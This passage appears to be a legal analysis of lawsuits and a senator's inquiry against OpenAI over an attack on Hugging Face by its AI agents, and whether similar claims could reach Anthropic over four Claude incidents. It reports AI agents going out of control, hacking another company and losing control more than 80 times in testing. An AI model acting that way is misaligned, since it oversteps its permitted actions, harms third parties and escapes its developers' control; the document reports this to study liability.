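Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley's inquiry is about the attack on Hugging Face. The suit by the nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is about the same attack and relies on California's own computer crime law. That law also requires knowledge, and the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. To bring the same case against Anthropic, a claimant would need evidence that Anthropic had similar knowledge.

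The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI would be easier to adapt. The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about its testing. It wants a court order, OpenAI's profits from the practices and $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. This approach requires neither proof that anyone meant to hack a company nor a victim willing to sue.

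OpenAI said California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A case against Anthropic would probably be weaker, because OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. In September, Hawley announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to them. Any new criminal penalties could not apply to the four Claude incidents, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.
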